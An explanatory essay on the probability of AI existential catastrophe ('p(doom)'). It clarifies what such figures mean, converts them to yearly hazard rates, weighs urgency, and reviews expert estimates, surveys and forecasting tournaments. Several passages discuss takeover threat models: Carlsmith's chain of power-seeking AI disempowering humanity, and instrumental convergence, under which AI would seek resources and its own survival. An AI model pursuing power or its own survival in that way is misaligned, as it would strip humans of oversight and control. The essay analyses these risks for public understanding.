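# How the probability of AI catastrophe bears on the urgency of acting

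## What does a p(doom) figure state, and what makes a risk urgent?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People who build AI, study it or worry about it give estimates from 0 to above 99 percent. A probability alone does not determine how much to spend on prevention or how soon to spend it. Yet many people with high estimates conclude that governments and companies must act at once, and many with low estimates conclude that there is no hurry.

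The term "p(doom)" comes from mathematical notation, where P(X) stands for the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum that took up the dangers of AI early. It remained an in-joke there for more than a decade, then spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and prominent researchers began to warn the public. It reached a still wider audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The economist Tim Harford (2026) used that statement as the starting point for his critique of the term, *The problem with P(doom)*.

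### A degree of belief

A p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of giving such figures, contrasts them with a finding by John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt used parish death records to find that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. His number was a frequency that anyone with the same records could recalculate. Humanity has never gone extinct, so p(doom) can't be calculated from a comparable count.

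Betting odds give a p(doom) figure a meaning without any need to count past cases. *What is "p(doom)"?*, from AISafety.info, uses the example of a sports match between two teams that have never met. Someone who gives team A a 20 percent chance of winning should regard odds of 4 to 1 as fair, because a one-pound bet on team A wins four pounds one time in five and loses one pound the other four times, which breaks even. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but a p(doom) of 20 percent expresses the same strength of belief.

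Probability theory requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Someone who puts existential catastrophe from AI at 20 percent cannot put extinction from AI at 30 percent, since extinction is one form of the catastrophe. But two people can look at the same evidence and give figures of 5 and 50 percent without either being inconsistent. One person's figure may also change from week to week, depending on what they have been thinking about. A figure does reduce the ambiguity of words like "optimist". When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist and then put it at about 15 percent.

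### Four choices behind every figure

Two people who both give a p(doom) of "20 percent" may be talking about different events. Isaac King's blog post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several readings of the term, among them death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death soon after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a risk analysis, similarly argues that precise-looking figures can hide large differences between assessments if the endpoint, time horizon and assumptions about deployment are not clear.

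Some insiders use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. A reader's comment under King's post gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both think that AI will very probably take power from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and puts p(doom) at 90 percent, while Bob counts only extinction and puts it at 5 percent. Alice wrongly concludes from Bob's figure that he expects humans to stay in charge.

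Forecasters sometimes choose a third endpoint because it is easier to define. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate, among other things, the chance that AI kills 10 percent of the world's population. That would mean some 800 million deaths, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. A permanent loss of control might kill nobody, so an estimate for one event is a poor substitute for an estimate of the other. People also differ over which causes to count. Some include only disasters in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, while others also include those in which people use AI as a weapon.

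A p(doom) figure depends on the period it covers. The forecasters in Harford's example put the chance of the 10 percent death toll at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Either number would be misleading without its year. A later deadline can only raise a person's figure or leave it unchanged, and some speakers set no deadline. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future.

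**Conditional on what.** A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another, and many p(doom) figures take for granted that someone builds human-level AI. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers to assume exactly that in one question and left it open in others. To turn a conditional figure into an overall one, multiply it by the probability of the condition. Suppose a person puts catastrophe at 25 percent given human-level AI, and the arrival of such AI at 80 percent:

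0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

The overall figure is 20 percent if weaker AI poses no existential danger. If this person instead sees a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in the 20 percent of futures without human-level AI, the overall figure rises by 0.2 percentage points (0.01 × 0.20).

Two people can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20 percent for different reasons. One might see an 80 percent chance of human-level AI and a 25 percent risk of catastrophe if it arrives, while the other sees a 50 percent chance and a 40 percent risk. If human-level AI arrived, the first person's estimate would rise to 25 percent and the second's to 40. Before then, a slump in AI progress should reassure the second person more than the first.

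**Whether prevention is assumed.** Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience of a talk by Soares. They borrowed a question from Grace and colleagues and told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they acknowledge that this instruction may have raised the answers. When a question has no such instruction, respondents make their own assumptions about prevention, usually without stating them.

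This matters more for decisions than the other choices do. Suppose someone expects a 30 percent risk if companies go ahead unimpeded and a 5 percent risk if governments intervene well, and thinks good intervention is 60 percent likely. Their overall figure is 0.6 × 5 plus 0.4 × 30, or 15 percent. A minister who hears only "15 percent" doesn't learn that the risk varies by 25 points depending on what the government does. Worse, a person with great faith in governments will report a low figure, which officials may then take as permission to do nothing. AISafety.info reports a related criticism from Michael Nielsen, that people in the AI industry treat the probability of doom as if their own choices could not change it.

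### From a headline figure to a yearly rate

Figures with different deadlines become comparable once one converts them into hazard rates. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines the hazard rate as the probability that the catastrophe strikes in a given month if the world has escaped it until then. The hazards of successive months can be summed. If H is their total over a period, the probability of catastrophe within that period is

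p = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. In Gan's example a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. The result falls a little short of 12 because a catastrophe in March leaves nobody exposed in April. Running the formula backwards gives H = −ln(1 − p), and dividing H by the number of years gives an average yearly rate.

If one person sees a 10 percent risk within ten years, H is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the rate is about 1.05 percent a year. If another sees a 20 percent risk by 2100, H is 0.223, spread over some 74 years, and the rate is about 0.3 percent a year. The first person gives the smaller headline figure but expects about three and a half times as much danger in each of the next ten years. Over that decade, the first person expects a 10 percent risk and the second about 3 percent. If the rate of 1.05 percent a year lasted until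 2100, the total risk would be about 54 percent.

Plain division gives nearly the same answer as the formula for small risks, but too low an answer for large ones. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the risk at 75 percent over 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. Plain division gives 4.2 percent a month, while the formula gives an average hazard of 7.7 percent. The same group has floated a legal cap of 1 percent a month for each frontier company. A single company that stayed exactly at the cap would reach the 11 percent a year of Gan's example, even though the cap is far below 7.7 percent a month.

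All these rates are averages, and danger from AI is unlikely to be spread evenly over time. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises as models become more capable. Without added protection, the hazard from the last and strongest model would be about 57 times a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month. Someone whose figure is 20 percent by 2100 may likewise place 15 of those points in the 2030s, in which case an average of 0.3 percent a year badly understates the danger of that decade. Asking the same person for estimates at two or three dates would show whether their risk is concentrated in this way, which a single figure with a single deadline cannot show.

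The rate also depends on what developers do. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger and unfamiliar model, and it builds up with every gain in ability. Slower development spreads the same gains over more months, so the monthly step hazard falls but its total stays the same, and the extra months add state hazard. Slower development therefore lowers the total risk only if somebody uses the added time to make the models safer.

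### When action pays, and when it is urgent

A risk's importance depends on how much is at stake, and its urgency depends on how much is lost by acting later instead of now. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid certain to destroy the Earth in 2300, and deflecting it would take thirty years. Nothing could be more important than deflecting it, but putting off the work until next year would make almost no difference. A leaking pipe is far less important but more urgent, because the damage grows until someone fixes it.

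Expected value handles the importance side. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so the expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability times the loss if it happens. An effort to prevent it usually removes only part of the risk. In its simplest form, the rule is that action pays when

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, L the loss, r the share of the risk that the effort removes, and C the cost of the effort in the same units as the loss.

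The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or one thousandth of the 8.2 billion people now alive. In terms of the rule, someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent, all of it extinction, would be assuming that mathematicians can remove a hundredth of the risk. Someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent would be assuming they can remove a tenth of it, a much bolder claim about what their work can do. The share removed measures tractability, and an error in it changes the answer as much as an equal proportional error in the probability.

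The size of the loss is also open to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that calculating an expected loss does not give an agreed value for humanity's future. Gowers's sum includes only people alive today, and anyone who also counts future generations will use a far larger L. Valuing a catastrophe in which humans survive without control over their future requires a judgement that goes beyond counting deaths.

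The rule does not consider timing. If an effort would cost the same and achieve the same in five years, passing the test gives no reason to begin this year. Acting is urgent only if waiting also loses something. Suppose a programme would halve the annual risk of catastrophe from the day it starts, every catastrophe means extinction, and only deaths among people now alive count. If one person puts the risk at 10 percent within ten years, a one-year delay adds about 43 million expected deaths, which is half of 1.05 percent of 8.2 billion. If another puts it at 20 percent by 2100, spread evenly, the same delay adds about 12 million. Yet the second person's total expected loss, over the longer period, is 1.6 billion lives, twice the first person's 820 million.

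Waiting can have disadvantages besides the danger in the meantime. An effort may take more resources later, or an opportunity may close, so even a risk with almost no hazard this year can call for work this year if preparation takes a long time. Conversely, a high hazard that no available effort can reduce is terrible but not urgent in this sense, because r is zero now and delay loses nothing. Waiting can even help. Gan allows that safety research may become more productive as models improve, but notes that research done later gives no protection against the hazards that come before it.

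The following sections take these quantities in turn, starting with the probability, where people get it and why they disagree about it. They then cover the value of reducing it, what is lost by waiting to act, and what is lost by delaying AI itself. How far anyone should trust the numbers is discussed after that, because it depends on the decisions they are used to make.

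## How do people arrive at their estimates, and what are they?

Most published estimates come from one of four sources: a person's overall judgement, several probabilities multiplied together, a survey of researchers, or a panel of forecasters. The estimates range from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. They differ partly because people are estimating the probability of different events.

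### Overall judgement

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave one of the best-known estimates. In August 2026 he told CNN that the probability was between 10 and 20 percent, as Scribner reports, and said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton explained roughly what goes into the feeling. Some people, he said, are sure that humans will stay in charge because they will build obedient machines, while others, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, are sure that AI will wipe everyone out. Hinton finds both views extreme and places the probability somewhere between them, but admits he doesn't know where. He settles on 10 to 20 percent because people are still the ones building these systems, and enough clever people with enough resources may find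 a way to make them safe. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent seemed reasonable and 1 percent would be silly, though nobody knows how to make a proper estimate.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang is right that the number doesn't come from science, as Hinton had already conceded. The bus comparison doesn't need an exact figure, since a passenger would also refuse to board at 5 percent or 2 percent. But it does need the true risk to be well above zero, which a gut feeling can't establish.

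Hinton's number also refers to different events in different sources. Constantin reports that Hinton puts the probability that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. In an interview that Fortune covered, Hinton gave the same range for the chance that AI takes control away from people, which might kill nobody. In a discussion that Digital Watch summarised in *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. These events can share a probability only if each almost always occurs with the others. More likely, Hinton uses the range to express how alarmed he is in general.

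His estimate of when the danger will arrive has changed more than his estimate of its probability. He told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or fewer. If a 10 percent risk that covered 40 years now covers 10, the average hazard rate roughly quadruples, from about 0.26 to 1.05 percent a year, though the headline figure stays the same.

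Other prominent people have given figures of this kind:

- Elon Musk has put his at around 20 percent. It is not independent of Hinton's. Musk told a conference in March 2024 that AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton on a chance of 10 or 20 percent, while Hinton told the interviewer in the Fortune story that he happened to agree with Musk.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent in 2023 for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included misuse of AI by people and states.
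- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99 percent. He argues that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever.
- Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number. In April 2026 he called any guess a wild one and described AI doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Yampolskiy's estimate depends heavily on the word "forever". A steady risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 1 percent over a decade and 10 percent over a century, but it passes 99.99 percent after about 9,200 years. Someone who expects that yearly risk and sets no deadline would therefore give a figure near 100 percent, but would be far less worried about the next decade than someone who expects a 10 percent risk by 2036.

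### Multiplying the steps

A person can instead break the path to disaster into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. His argument has six premises, with a probability for each on the assumption that all those above it are true:

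1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
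5. This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percent by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

The breakdown lets critics say exactly where they disagree and lets readers update individual numbers. If a reader now considers it settled that companies can build such systems and want to, they can replace 65 and 80 percent with 100. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the overall risk nearly doubles to 9.9 percent, even though the reader hasn't changed their mind about how hard it is to make AI safe.

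Small errors in the steps compound, however. If Carlsmith had rated every premise except the last ten percentage points higher, his final estimate would be 12 percent. If he had rated those premises ten points lower, it would be 1.8 percent. Few people could defend choosing 40 percent rather than 50 for the difficulty of building safe AI, yet differences of that size in either direction produce final estimates that vary more than sixfold.

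Yudkowsky has a more pointed objection, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing the path to an event into enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely, because people hesitate to give any stage a probability of 97 or 99 percent. Someone who would give a claim 90 percent as a whole might split it into four parts, give each a cautious 85 percent, and end up with 52 percent without having learned anything new. People also tend to judge the later stages by today's conditions. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, then safety tests have failed and companies have deployed the systems anyway, so a complete loss of control is more likely at that point than it looks today.

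Estimating each step as if the earlier ones had already happened solves both problems, and Carlsmith defined his probabilities that way. If the conditional probabilities are right, the length of the chain introduces no bias. Splitting a scenario into steps also protects against the opposite mistake of overestimating its probability, which people often do when it is vivid and detailed, because multiplying the probabilities shows how many things have to go wrong.

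A chain also pushes the figure down because it follows only one route to disaster, and careful conditioning doesn't fix this. Carlsmith's chain leaves out people using AI as a weapon and every catastrophe after 2070. Suppose the omitted catastrophes have a 3 percent chance of happening if his route does not end in catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 8 percent. Even if all six of his numbers were right, his 5 percent would be a minimum for AI catastrophe as a whole.

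Which outcome a person breaks into steps can matter even more. If catastrophe requires six steps, each 80 percent likely, its probability is 26 percent. But a pessimist might instead list six things that must all go well for humanity to survive, also at 80 percent each, and get a 26 percent chance of survival, or a 74 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone who tries both methods and gets answers this far apart has assigned inconsistent probabilities.

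### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey collects many judgements, though each may rest on no more than Hinton's does. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

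The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. A journalist reporting what the typical researcher thinks should use the median, because the mean also reflects how high the most worried researchers' estimates are. Two articles about the same survey can leave very different impressions depending on which figure they use.

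The wording of the question also changed the answers. Grace and colleagues gave another group of respondents a version that named a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI, and the median was higher, at 10 percent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Naming the cause probably brought to mind a danger that many people who answered the general question had not considered.

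Wording had a much larger effect on questions about timing. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116, even though the two milestones are nearly the same. If a change of wording can move a date by 69 years, a difference of a few points between two surveys of p(doom) is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

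About 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied. It is hard to say whether this makes the survey's estimates too high or too low. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, but researchers who thought AI likely to destroy humanity may have avoided the field. Kestin and Soares raise a similar point about career choice, and add that researchers' knowledge of the technical difficulties could raise their estimates.

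Estimates vary greatly with who is asked, as in Kestin and Soares's results. The 89 people who answered both before and after a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* started with a median in the band from 40 to 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' 5 percent. They had chosen to attend, and the instruction to assume largely unimpeded development may have raised their answers further. After roughly an hour of talk and discussion, the median rose to the band from 60 to 80 percent. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Most people in the audience kept the same answer, but the twenty-point shift in the median after one evening shows that the group's estimate was not settled.

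The survey by Grace and colleagues is also three years old. It records what researchers thought shortly after GPT-4 came out, before companies sold capable AI agents, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the field's current view.

### Forecasting panels

With a panel, researchers can ask more precise questions than in a survey, and can include people who practise forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The respondents were AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of highly accurate short-range forecasts.

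The institute asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Respondents answered for two scenarios of AI progress. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid.

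This design separates how fast AI will progress from how dangerous it will be at a given pace, which a single p(doom) combines. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and rules out anything in between, would get 6 percent from the experts' numbers, while someone sure of rapid progress would get 10 percent.

The institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the median rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08 to 1 percent, so the speed of progress makes its largest proportional difference in the near term. Forecasters on both sides wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

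The panel's medians for the rapid scenario are 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Under the hazard formula, they imply an average rate of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 percent after that. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade implies over 1 percent a year. This is at least five times the panel's rate, even though his estimate is for a far worse event and the panel was assuming rapid progress.

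Experts on the panel also thought AI would account for much of the total risk of catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100 was 15 percent. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk from each expert's estimates, and the median share was 67 percent in the rapid scenario and roughly 30 percent in the slow one.

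The panel's threshold, like the one in Harford's example, does not match p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's people as catastrophic, not existential, if humanity can recover. The panel's numbers may therefore overstate the risk of extinction, and they leave out a permanent loss of control that causes few deaths.

The choice of threshold can affect an estimate more than anything else. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Depending on the threshold, the same panel's estimate for 2050 can be 62 percent or 1 percent.

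### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives higher figures for a much nearer deadline. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, consulted 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method. Experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's answers and may then revise their own. This clears up misunderstandings and keeps famous experts from swaying the group.

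If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts on average saw a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a 21 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks do. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 percent. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, both averages fall to 12 percent. This is one of the few published estimates of how much prevention could achieve, but Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

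"Catastrophe" here means any of three things: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. This breadth explains how false information could score 12.8 percent, which would be surprising if only a million deaths counted. A $100 billion loss would be serious but survivable for the world economy, so a large part of these probabilities may have nothing to do with human survival.

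The percentages also cannot be added up, because the risks overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a single event might account for several risks. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10 percent each would make at least one catastrophe 85 percent likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one occurs, and they warn against inferring that it is high. The averages are means, so a few very worried experts can pull them up, as happened with Grace and colleagues' 16.2 percent.

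Later accounts left out much of this detail. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions. That passage did not mention financial losses. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of the same percentages. A reader could easily conclude that 272 experts put p(doom) at 20 percent within five years, although nobody had asked them about extinction.

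The table lists each of the main estimates with its event, deadline and condition. "Open" means the person gave no deadline or condition.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" | Open | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Open | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse | Open | Open | 10–25% |
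| Musk, 2024 | AI ends humanity | Open | Open | 10–20% |
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe | Open | Open | 99.99% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | None; includes the chance that such AI is never built | About 5%; over 10% from 2022 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Open | Open | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
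| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow AI progress | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | Dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
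| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | The same | 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | Mean 12% |

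## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

These estimates differ partly because they cover different events and deadlines, but a large gap remains when everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried twice to close this gap, and most of it remained both times. In 2022 it offered people money to persuade each other, and in 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly to debate for eight weeks.

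### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both while discussing them with teammates. The institute offered prizes for reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

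Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out who deserves a prize. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so AI experts who answered:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
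|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters disagree most, in proportion, about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Results from a follow-up survey suggest that timing matters. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070, the median superforecaster put extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The median expert put it at 6 and 7 percent, so the estimates for 2200 were little more than a factor of two apart. The comparison with the earlier estimates is rough because the follow-up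 question did not define extinction.

Months of discussion changed few participants' minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. They also note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would forecast the same way. Their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without bias.

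Participants who predicted others' forecasts best also gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events decades away, so these results may not favour the low figures. The top fifth of experts was also only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who had often discussed forecasts with one another.

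### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics of the tournament thought the two sides had not engaged enough with each other. The institute ran a second project in April and May 2023, partly to test this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The institute recruited eleven concerned participants, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and expected each of them to give more than 10 percent.

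Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for questions that might change either person's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could describe most of the other's arguments much as the other side would.

The median sceptic's probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response to AI from governments and the public, which had grown after GPT-4's release, so the debate itself may explain little of even this small change. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover.

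That last change is possible because the project defined catastrophe more narrowly than most people do when they give a p(doom). It counted extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left many people alive and prosperous would not count. But the sceptics' low estimates did not depend only on a few people surviving in remote places. When the institute asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1 percent and the other group's was 32 percent.

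### Disagreements about facts

Differences in values seem to explain little of this dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The study used language models to break each argument into premises, including ones the speaker left unstated. The models paired optimists with pessimists and identified the premises on which the two could not both be right. When settling one disagreement would also resolve another, only the first counted as a root.

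Among 209 conclusions about existential risk, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 25.7 percent forecasts, 19.0 percent present facts, and 11.1 percent values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage if another system failed.

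Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. That is good evidence that the models interpreted the arguments correctly, but it doesn't show that settling a premise would have changed a guest's mind. Podcast guests also choose which reasons to give in public. Still, the 2023 collaboration gave people two months to bring up deeper moral differences, and it also found that they disagreed mainly about how the world works.

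**Speed of progress.** Both sides of the collaboration thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

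The two groups disagree much less about the next thousand years. The concerned put the probability of a severe outcome in that period at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. If the sceptics' 30 percent is spread evenly, the risk is about 0.036 percent a year, or only 2.7 percent by 2100. The concerned expected most of their 40 percent before 2100. The two groups therefore nearly agree on how important the risk is but disagree widely on how urgent it is.

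**Difficulty of alignment.** Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. Concerned participants argued that many capable researchers had worked on it with limited success. They also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things to achieve them, such as resources and their own survival. Sceptics saw no convincing reason to expect that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and thought that testing and good, though imperfect, safeguards would probably be enough.

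If alignment were solved by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2 percent, by their own estimates, and the sceptics' would be 0.10 percent. The concerned group gave such a solution only a 5 percent chance. Most of their worry depends on a technical problem that the sceptics either expect people to solve or don't think would be fatal.

**Society's response.** Sceptics expected dangers to become visible before they became critical, leaving time to correct mistakes. Concerned participants expected commercial and political competition to make developers careless. This is the only factual question on which events during the project visibly changed estimates. One participant lowered an estimate from 60 to 30 percent, partly because slowing or stopping dangerous research had come to seem more feasible.

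### Who has to prove what

Even people who agree on all these facts can start from different assumptions about what happens by default. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so many unlikely things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct within a century. The concerned thought humans would survive only if many things went right, because other species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

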